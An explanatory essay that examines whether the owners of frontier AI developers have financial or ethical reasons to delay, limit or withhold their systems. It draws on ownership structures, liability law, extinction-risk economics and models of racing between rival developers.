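# Do private owners of frontier AI developers have reason to hold their systems back?

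## Who owns the frontier developers, and what holding back means

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse), Microsoft, and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI and its Grok models. China has DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others. Training a model means running vast amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months, until the system can write, program or carry out long tasks. The company then decides who may use the model and for what.

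Private owners, or people they appoint, make those decisions. "Privately owned" here means owned by persons, funds, foundations or shareholders rather than by a state. In finance, "private" usually means that a company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and Anthropic stopped being private in that sense on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. It is still privately owned in the wider sense, as are Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft, although anyone can buy their shares.

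### Four forms of restraint

Restraint is a choice to delay, limit, withhold or stop training, releasing or selling an AI system that the company could otherwise have gone ahead with. It takes four forms:

- Stopping or slowing training: a developer leaves a training run switched off for a month because its engineers cannot yet monitor what the model does.
- Delaying release: a developer finishes a model in March and keeps it back until June for more safety tests.
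- Limiting access: Anthropic let only selected users into a programme for Mythos Preview, a model with unusual power in cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.
- Refusing a customer or a use: a developer sells a model to a police force but forbids the force to identify faces in a crowd with it.

A company is holding a system back only if the company "could otherwise have gone ahead with" it. Postponing a model because chips have run short, or because the model does not work well, does not count. Some cases are hard to classify. In the same prospectus that describes the Mythos programme, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, to keep its computing capacity for research and safety. That may be restraint, or it may be an ordinary decision about where scarce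 chips earn most. Outsiders rarely see the option that a company turned down, so its own account of why it waited needs to be checked against other evidence.

Under this definition, withholding a model counts as restraint whether the developer fears lawsuits or acts from conscience. The self-interested cases are probably more informative here, because the question is about incentives.

### Votes and profits

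Owning a company normally brings a say in what it does (control rights) and a claim on what it earns (cash-flow rights). Ordinary shares carry both, with one vote and one slice of profit per share, but the two can be separated. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a small investor's guide to Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public), points out that buyers get a part of the company and of any rise in its price, but not the power to decide what it does.

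Anthropic separates voting power from profit more thoroughly than most. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a listing, describes a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim to profit. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share. Class N stock carries full economic rights and almost no votes, and its holders are mainly business partners. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, all of it in Class N stock.

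People who control a company but own little of it bear little of the financial loss from their decisions. Anthropic's co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. If holding back a model reduced the company's value by $100 billion, the founders would lose about $10 billion on paper, of which only about $2 billion would be wealth they meant to keep. The other shareholders would lose $90 billion. The founders would also bear only a tenth of the loss if a reckless gamble failed, so both restraint and recklessness would cost them much less than the other shareholders. Separating votes from profits therefore gives controllers more room to follow their own aims, whatever those are.

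Dual-class share structures are common in technology companies. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Frontier developers fall into three types, according to who holds the control rights. A company is founder-controlled if one founder or a small group has enough votes to decide most shareholder matters. It is mission-controlled if a body with a stated public purpose and no claim to private profit can appoint or remove most of the directors. It is investor-controlled if the people who supply the capital, expecting a financial return, choose the board.

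### Who controls whom

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Developer | Who controls it | Who takes the profit | Listed? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders cast 50.1% of votes on most other matters | Public shareholders, staff, co-founders (about 10%), Amazon (14.7%), Google (13.7%) | Yes, since November 2026 | Mission and founder |
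| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors | In October 2025: Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47%; new investors have bought in since | No | Mission |
| Google (Alphabet) | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half the votes | Alphabet's shareholders | Yes | Founder |
| Meta | Co-founder Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of the votes | Meta's shareholders, Zuckerberg among them with a minority stake | Yes | Founder |
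| SpaceX (xAI) | Founder Elon Musk | Musk (46.4% in June 2026) and other shareholders | Yes, since June 2026 | Founder |
| Microsoft | A board that shareholders elect, with one vote per share and no dominant holder | Microsoft's shareholders | Yes | Investor |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng | Liang (67.4%) and outside investors, some of them state-backed | No | Founder |
| Alibaba | A partnership of senior managers nominates most of the board; shareholders vote on the nominees | Alibaba's shareholders | Yes | Investor, with strong managers |

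Alphabet and Meta both have a class of shares with ten votes each, held mostly by their founders. The figure for Musk's holding in SpaceX comes from Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk holds only 46.4% of SpaceX*; it measures his share of the stock, and no other holder has more than 4%. Microsoft is the only American company in the table that fully fits the investor-controlled type. At most of these firms, shareholders could not outvote the people in charge, which limits the pressure they can apply.

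Several of the companies mix types. Anthropic meets two of the definitions. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the trust's own share has no economic rights, so the company is mission-controlled. But the founders decide most other shareholder votes. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic is more founder-controlled than the board seats suggest.

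OpenAI has a simpler chain of command. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that the nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has no private owners to enrich, but it held 26% of the company in October 2025, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. By the end of that year the Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A charity whose endowment is largely one company's stock has some reason to want that stock to rise, since its grants depend on it. Anthropic's trustees do not have that particular incentive, because their share pays nothing.

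The split has certainly changed since, though no newer percentages are public. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and in November it closed about the first $11 billion of another round, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June, then postponed it. Its president, Greg Brockman, now thinks it will be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

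DeepSeek is a borderline case of private ownership. Liang Wenfeng's stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4% in November, according to the registry filings cited in Business Today's *Meet Liang Wenfeng*, but he remains firmly in charge. In the first outside funding round, most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, without votes and with a five-year bar on selling. A Chinese state fund was allowed to invest directly and keep its voting rights, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, though Reuters, the-original source of the report, could not independently confirm the terms. State-backed institutions also joined the larger second round. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* puts their portion at 27% of about $15 billion, or roughly 5% of a company worth $86 billion. On those numbers DeepSeek is still controlled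 by its founder, although a small shareholding is a poor measure of the Chinese state's influence over a domestic firm.

The companies also own stakes in each other. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing capacity and holds 13.7% of it. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and bought Anthropic stock alongside the listing. If Anthropic takes a customer from Google, Google's shareholders get a little of the money back through its stake, so losing a market hurts them slightly less than it would hurt the owners of a company without such stakes.

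### Four terms from economics and law

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in a decision, so it does not appear in the decision-maker's accounts. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the loss. The developer suffers it only if a court, a regulator or angry customers make it pay.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than what they put into the company. If a company worth $1 trillion does $5 trillion of damage, its shares can fall to zero, but its owners don't have to pay the other $4 trillion.

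Franchise value is the present value of the future profits a company expects if it survives and keeps its position. The larger it is, the more the owners would lose if the business closed, which gives them a selfish reason for caution.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both PBCs, but this duty leaves their directors wide discretion over how much profit to give up.

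### Much to lose, and much that others would lose

The case for expecting restraint starts with how much the owners could lose. At the offer price, the Anthropic co-founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion. Bloomberg estimates Liang's fortune, most of it DeepSeek stock, at $55 billion. Nearly all of this wealth is franchise value. Anthropic's offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, but The Tech Portal reports that it had an operating loss of $567 million in the previous quarter, on revenue of just under $17 billion, so buyers were paying for future profits. One catastrophe that investigators traced to a Claude model could wipe out most of those profits through lawsuits, a ban or the loss of customers. In the very worst disasters, the owners and their families would be among the victims, and diversifying their investments would not protect them.

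This argument holds only if owners expect to still have their shares when the harm occurs. Anthropic's co-founders and larger holders cannot sell for up to a year after the listing. After that, an owner who sees trouble coming could, in principle, sell before the public does.

However, most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a delay of several months would cost the $1.1 trillion company's shareholders $20 billion and lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would destroy the company and do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else. (All these figures except the company's value are invented.) The delay would save shareholders an expected $11 billion, so they would lose $9 billion on balance and would rather go ahead. It would also save outsiders an expected $50 billion, so it is clearly worthwhile when their losses are counted.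 Shareholders have a huge stake in the company's survival, but it is too small relative to the total damage to justify the delay for them.

Delay makes less financial sense if a competitor releases a similar system anyway. It then no longer removes a full percentage point of risk, and may remove hardly any, while customers leave for the competitor and the cost rises above $20 billion. The cost of delay also includes computing capacity that the company has already promised to pay for. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The amount due in that period averages about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than the company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Withholding one new model would not stop sales of the older ones, but a company with such large bills cannot keep losing customers for long.

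Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making much the same point, that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it has AI systems build better AI systems. A promise to hold back only if rivals do the same is conditional restraint. The Straits Times also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. That warning is weak evidence that Anthropic would give up profit for safety, since companies include such warnings in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

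## Economic models of a single owner: what is gained and lost by waiting

For an owner with no rivals, the choice between releasing a finished model now and delaying it for safety work comes down to four quantities:

- c: the profit that the company loses by delaying.
- d: the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of a disaster.
- W: the value of the company to its shareholders. Limited liability makes this the most they can lose.
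- H: the cost of the disaster to everyone, shareholders included.

Waiting costs the shareholders c for certain. It also reduces the risk of harm by d, which saves them an expected d × W, where W is what they would lose if the harm occurred. An owner who cares only about money therefore waits if d is greater than c/W. Society gains from the delay if d is greater than c/H, where H is what society would lose.

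In an example with invented figures, the company is worth $1.5 trillion, the disaster would cost $50 trillion and the delay costs $5 billion. The company's value is close to Anthropic's at its offer price if one counts shares promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal. The owner waits only if the delay lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.33 percentage points, while for society 0.01 points is enough. If the delay would lower it by 0.1 points, the owner releases the model, although waiting would prevent $50 billion of expected harm for $5 billion. Cheaper safety work lowers both thresholds, but the owner's stays 33 times as high as society's because the disaster would cost 33 times what the company is worth.

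The comparison is a little unfair to the owner, since customers also lose when a useful model arrives late. If they lose $45 billion on top of the company's $5 billion, society's threshold rises to 0.1%. It reaches the owner's 0.33% only if the delay costs society about $167 billion in all, or $33 for every dollar the company loses. If the delay costs society more than that, a profit-seeking owner would be too cautious. Losses that large seem unlikely for a slightly better programming assistant, but not absurd for a system that could cure a major disease.

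A model of this kind can show which quantities matter and how they trade off, but not how large they are. Accounts and share prices give a rough idea of c and W, but nobody has a record of past AI disasters from which to calculate d. Two people who care about the same things and have read the same accounts can disagree about a release because one thinks three months of testing removes 0.2 points of risk and the other thinks it removes 0.5.

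### The cost of a delay

A value of $5 billion for c seems realistic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, so $5 billion is about 27 days of its sales. With the older models still on sale, a delay would cost it only the extra revenue from the new one. If the new model increased revenue by 30%, holding it back for a quarter would forgo about $5.1 billion. Revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, so a 30% increase is plausible, although new models were surely not the only cause of that growth.

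Lost revenue normally overstates lost profit, because a company that sells less also spends less. Anthropic has less room to cut spending, because it owes $69.8 billion within twelve months, mostly for computing capacity. It owes this money whether or not it releases anything, so the payments are not a cost of delay. But because they are fixed, most of each dollar of lost revenue is lost profit, unless the company can put the idle chips to good use in research or rent them out.

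The payments would not force Anthropic to rush a release to stay solvent. The Tech Portal puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September, nearly twice the amount due within the year, and Anthropic raised another $107.3 billion around the listing. The full $895 billion of commitments is more of a problem, because it equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay it only if sales keep growing quickly, and a delay that slowed this growth would cost far more than $5 billion. Owners therefore partly choose their own cost of delay, because signing long contracts for chips before anyone knows whether the next models will be safe makes later restraint more expensive, whatever the owners intended.

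### The benefit of a delay

Delay lowers risk partly because engineers use the time to find and fix faults. It can also lower risk by letting people learn whether the technology is dangerous before they depend on it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models this second effect. In the model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

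Every year without a disaster makes a disaster look less likely. Suppose people start with a 20% belief that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 30% a year (both figures are invented). After five years without a disaster, the belief should fall to about 5%. The best policy for society is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where harm would be smallest and speeding up later. If the potential damage is large, adoption should be slower for a faster-growing technology, because the damage grows with the technology's power and a short delay takes little from a very large future gain.

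Private firms adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy.

For a frontier developer, the argument favours releasing a model in stages. However, it relies on the assumption, made "mostly for simplicity", that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely the technology has spread. In practice, much of the information probably comes from use. A developer that locks a model away learns less about it than one that gives it to a few hundred supervised customers, so limited access may reduce risk more than a complete halt of the same length.

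Waiting is also worth more before an irreversible step. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them.

### Patient and impatient owners

People often argue that founders and families make careful owners because they expect to hold their shares for decades. In the waiting condition, patience raises W. An owner's discount rate is the yearly rate at which he marks down future money. Suppose a company earns a constant $30 billion a year forever (again an invented figure). Its franchise value is $1,000 billion to a patient owner who discounts at 3% and $250 billion to an impatient one who discounts at 12%.

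If a delay costs a one-off $5 billion, waiting is worthwhile for the patient owner if it reduces the risk by more than 0.5%, and for the impatient owner if it reduces the risk by more than 2%. The claim about long horizons holds here. Since $5 billion is two months' profit, waiting in such cases is worthwhile if the risk reduction is greater than the discount rate times the delay in years.

But a delay may do lasting damage, for example because customers leave and never return. Suppose it permanently reduces the value of the franchise by 2%. The patient owner then loses $20 billion by waiting and the impatient owner loses $5 billion, but both wait only if the delay lowers the risk of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. The threshold is the same because patience raises the value of the lost customers and the value of what a disaster would destroy by the same proportion.

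Patience regains some of its importance if the disaster would come much later than the cost of preventing it. The last two rows of the table assume a disaster ten years after release.

| | Patient owner (3%) | Impatient owner (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise value | $1,000 billion | $250 billion |
| Risk reduction needed: one-off cost of $5 billion, immediate disaster | 0.5% | 2% |
| Risk reduction needed: lasting loss of 2%, immediate disaster | 2% | 2% |
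| Risk reduction needed: one-off cost of $5 billion, disaster in ten years | 0.7% | 6.2% |
| Risk reduction needed: lasting loss of 2%, disaster in ten years | 2.7% | 6.2% |

A company without rivals would mostly face one-off costs from waiting, since its customers could not switch to a competitor. A long horizon therefore helps most where there is little competition, and no frontier developer is in that position today. Listing on a stock exchange also reduces the difference between patient and impatient owners. A shareholder who plans to sell next year still cares about distant profits if buyers do, because the share price includes them. But the price reflects only the dangers that buyers can see.

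### Harm that a company cannot pay for

The gap between W and H is a version of what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem, in which liability does not fully deter someone who could not pay for all the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. His corporate example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. In his model, parties with very few assets take no care, and above that level care increases with wealth.

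Growth alone does not show that frontier developers have become more careful, because the cost of delay, c, grows too. In mid-2025 Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and had annualised revenue of about $2 billion. Its value has since grown 18-fold and its revenue more than 30-fold. A delay that loses a given share of sales therefore costs more, relative to the company's value, than it did then.

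Whether owners wait also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 1% chance of the $50 trillion disaster, and that a delay costing $5 billion would cut this to 0.9%. Under strict liability, the delay saves the owners of the $1.5 trillion company an expected $1.5 billion, which is less than it costs, so they release the model now. Under negligence, a company that waits has met its duty of care and owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Waiting therefore saves the owners the full 1% chance of losing $1.5 trillion, an expected $15 billion, so they wait.

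Shavell proves that, in general, negligence induces proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. But this result depends on courts knowing what a careful developer would have done, and they have little settled practice to go by. My example also assumes that the owners lose their money only through the courts, but angry customers or a government ban could ruin a careful company too.

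Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, since few potential injurers will buy enough cover voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would otherwise never have to bear. Shavell finds that compulsory cover produces the right level of care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, it makes matters worse, because a fully insured company no longer has its own money at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such rules may keep out parties with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile. To judge how careful a frontier AI developer is, an insurer would have to inspect its training runs and safety tests.

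Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined whether developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He considers it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail to pay, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought many of the start-ups plausibly would fail to pay, given their finances in mid-2025, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. Anthropic now has more than $120 billion in cash.

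Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem and gives more weight to the race for market share and to overconfident founders. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he favours compulsory insurance for catastrophes. But this conclusion weakens the standard argument for such insurance and contradicts his own earlier work, so I see little reason to suspect bias.

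This holds only for harm of about $20 billion. The $50 trillion disaster is 2,500 times as large, and no developer could pay for it. Insurers could not either, because American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of only about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against the disasters that people worry about most.

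Trout also objects that the standard model counts only the assets a company has today and ignores its future profits. That is a good reason to use market value for W, since owners who could lose those profits have more reason to be careful than the balance sheet suggests. But if a disaster destroyed Anthropic's business, its shareholders would lose over $1 trillion, while the people suing it could recover little beyond some cash and equipment, because very little future profit would remain.

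When a company could afford to pay for a harm, the main reason its owners would undercount it is probably that the company may never have to pay. If courts trace only a quarter of a $20 billion loss to the developer (an invented share), its owners will count only $5 billion when deciding whether to wait.

Debt creates a related temptation, which Michael Jensen and William Meckling described in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Suppose a company has assets of $100 billion and owes $80 billion. A gamble would turn the assets into $140 billion or $40 billion with equal probability, destroying $10 billion on average. The shareholders' stake is worth $20 billion without the gamble. With it, they get $60 billion or nothing, which averages $30 billion. The creditors lose $20 billion on average. Lenders who foresee this can charge higher interest or put restrictions in the loan contract, but members of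 the public whom an AI system might harm have no such contract. Anthropic's suppliers would be among the creditors if it failed. As long as its shares are worth over $1 trillion, its owners have too much to lose for this to matter much, but the temptation would grow if the share price collapsed.

### Owners who count other people's losses

The models so far assume that the owner cares only about money. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, drop that assumption. In their model, a founder chooses between a "dirty" course, which earns more but damages outsiders, and a "clean" one. She puts a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 on the damage, and chooses the clean course if λ is greater than the profit she gives up divided by the damage she avoids.

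In the first example, where waiting reduces the risk by 0.1%, it costs the shareholders $5 billion and saves them $1.5 billion, for a net loss of $3.5 billion. It saves outsiders an expected $48.5 billion. The founder waits if λ, the value she places on a stranger's dollar, exceeds 3.5/48.5, or about seven cents.

Even this condition may be too demanding. Hart and Zingales assume that someone with a tenth of the shares feels responsible for a tenth of the damage, so the size of the stake cancels out. But the person who makes the decision may feel responsible for all of it. In that case, Anthropic's co-founders, with a stake of about 10%, would bear only $350 million of the $3.5 billion, and a weight of less than one cent per dollar would be enough to make them wait. This is the most favourable conclusion economic theory offers about controllers with small stakes.

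But a founder who believes her model will save lives will count delay itself as a harm to outsiders. If she puts that harm at $50 billion, caring more about outsiders makes her release sooner. Hart and Zingales also acknowledge that a board allowed to pursue ethical aims can use them as cover for its own interests.

The economist Milton Friedman argued instead that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals. Hart and Zingales reply that this makes sense only where individuals can use the money to undo the damage done in making it. A $50 trillion disaster does not meet that condition, because no donation could reverse it.

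In the same model, ordinary investors pay full price for shares in a dirty company as long as they had no part in its decision. If real investors behave this way, restraint alone will not raise a company's share price, and whether the company holds back will depend heavily on who makes the decision.

Some investors have a financial reason to care about outsiders. Large pension funds and index funds are called universal owners because they own a slice of nearly every listed company. A disaster that bankrupted banks and airlines would lower the value of their other holdings. Suppose $10 trillion of the $50 trillion harm falls on other listed companies. An investor who holds the same fraction of every company stands to lose in proportion to $11.5 trillion rather than $1.5 trillion, and so wants the delay if it brings a risk reduction of at least 0.04%, instead of 0.33%. This threshold is much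 closer to society's 0.01%, but it still leaves out everyone whose losses don't show up in share prices.

The same investor would also bear part of what other listed companies lose by getting the model late, which pushes the threshold back up. Hart and Zingales point out that managers who maximise the combined value of many firms may avoid costly failures of coordination but may also exploit the firms' joint monopoly power. Universal owners might like a slower AI industry because it could charge more. But they have little say at most frontier developers, although Microsoft is an exception.

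### When the owner would die too

Limited liability would not protect the owners from human extinction, so that risk needs separate treatment. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting in return for faster growth. His model gives this choice to a social planner, an imaginary ruler who weighs everyone's welfare, rather than to a company.

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile if the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American that value is about 6, since Jones puts a year of life at around $250,000 and a year's consumption at around $40,000. If the risk is 1% a year, the ratio is 10 and the planner uses AI, but if the risk is 2%, the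 ratio is 5 and the planner shuts it down at once. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", so the result isn't advice, but it shows that a difference of one percentage point in the yearly risk can reverse the decision.

If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the planner stops running it once people are rich enough for the value of life to reach 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With a low risk aversion coefficient of 1, the planner runs AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

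On this reasoning, billionaires should be more cautious than other people because they have little to gain from consuming more. Yet Jones (2025) wonders in lecture slides whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse", and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion will make the decision. Both are conjectures, but the selection effect seems plausible to me because cautious people rarely start companies like these.

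Longer lives change the result more than higher incomes do. In a second version of the model, with a one-time risk, a planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 accepts at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. If AI also halves death rates, the limit rises to 29%. An owner who mainly wants to stay alive might therefore hurry to build AI if he expects it to cure what would otherwise kill him.

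Greater patience can again lower or raise the acceptable risk. In a more extreme scenario, where AI makes consumption unlimited, Jones finds that caring more about the future lowers this risk from 7% to 3%. If death rates also halve, caring more about the future raises it from 30% to 91%.

The owner has a strong personal reason to avoid extinction, since he would die too, but his threshold for delay is still far higher than society's. If he values his life at twice his fortune, his loss from extinction is three times his loss from bankruptcy, and his threshold in the first example falls from 0.33% to 0.11%. Society's threshold falls much further. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, which comes to some $3,400 trillion for the population of the United States alone. At that value, a $5 billion delay is worthwhile for society if it lowers the risk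 of extinction by about one in 680,000. The owner's threshold is more than 700 times that.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that purely selfish people, meaning those who place no value on future generations, should in most scenarios spend at least 1% of national income every year on reducing the risk, and 15.8% with his baseline figures. This result does not carry over to a single owner, because everyone in the model pays at the same time and each person's contribution helps reduce the risk for all. An owner who delays a model pays for the reduction alone and, if selfish, values only the lower risk to his own life.

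## Economic models of competition: when a rival will not wait

In the models so far, the owner has no competitors. When a rival is close behind, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

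A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that drops to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and a win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But its disaster risk also rises by one percentage point in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. In general, each team chooses s = µ/(en), or 1 if that exceeds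 1.

At 0.5, half of all races end in disaster. Neither team has gained anything by cutting corners, because each still wins half the time. Each team's average payoff is 0.25, but it would have been 0.5 if both had taken every precaution.

The formula changes if teams know more. A team that knows its own capability x, but not its rival's, chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1). With two teams and e = 1, that is half its capability, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is ∆/e, where ∆ is the gap between the top two teams, again with a ceiling of 1. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower could win by choosing a level just below 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it expects from staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower can win only by going below 0.3, and it can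 expect 0.3 by staying behind, so it has no reason to try.

The table gives the probability of disaster for µ = 1, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

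Enmity makes the race more dangerous in every version, and the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Extra teams usually add danger. But if capability matters much more than corner-cutting, and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners. For example, when the relative importance of capability (µ) is 6 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

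The result about knowledge assumes that even the smallest lead wins the whole race. Under that assumption, the public leaderboards that rank every new model look harmful. If a small lead only improved the odds of winning, companies that learned they were far apart might compete less hard, and the leaderboards could do more good than harm.

### What the owner's motives change

Armstrong and colleagues do not distinguish one kind of owner from another, but their measure of enmity, e, can represent the differences. In a winner-takes-all market, an owner who cares only about money has an e of 1, because a rival's success and a disaster both leave his shares worthless, and limited liability stops him from losing more than that. An owner who wants safe AI to exist, and does not mind who sells it, has an e close to 0, and two such owners would take every precaution.

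One such owner is not enough. When everyone can see who is ahead, the leader's safety level is ∆/e, because anything higher would tempt the follower to undercut it. The e in that formula is the follower's, although the paper gives all teams the same e. If the follower wants only money, a leader with a lead of 0.3 cannot exceed a safety level of 0.3 and still expect to win, whatever its own motives.

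A leader that did not mind losing could do better for the world. If it took every precaution and promised not to fight back, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7. But the leader would have to trust the follower to choose that level rather than a much lower one, and mission-minded owners probably find it hardest to hold back when they have to rely on that trust.

Suppose a leader cares only that the winning AI is safe (all the figures here are invented). If it rushes, it has a 90% chance of winning, and its AI has a 70% chance of being safe. If it takes care, those chances are 50% and 90%. When it thinks its rival's AI has a 90% chance of being safe, it takes care, because that gives a 90% chance of a safe outcome, compared with 72% from rushing. When it thinks the rival's AI has only a 30% chance of being safe, it rushes, because that gives a 66% chance of a safe outcome,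 compared with 60% from taking care. It rushes whenever it puts the rival's chance below 45%. A leader interested only in profit would rush in both cases, so a safety mission changes the decision only if the company thinks its competitors' AI is reasonably likely to be safe.

Founders who left a rival because they thought it careless are unlikely to think well of it, and Anthropic's public reasoning is consistent with this. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. He adds that every lab may believe it is more careful than the others, in which case each concludes that it should keep going.

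### Why companies that would all gain from waiting do not wait

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each company thinks it does better by defecting. The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust that the others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage for one that defects, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

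In a simple example of how these conditions work together, two companies can each wait or release. If both wait, each makes $10 billion. If both release, each makes $4 billion, because an accident that hurts them both is more likely. If only one waits, it makes $1 billion and the other makes $12 billion. Each company makes more by releasing whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to wait does not by itself give it a financial reason to wait.

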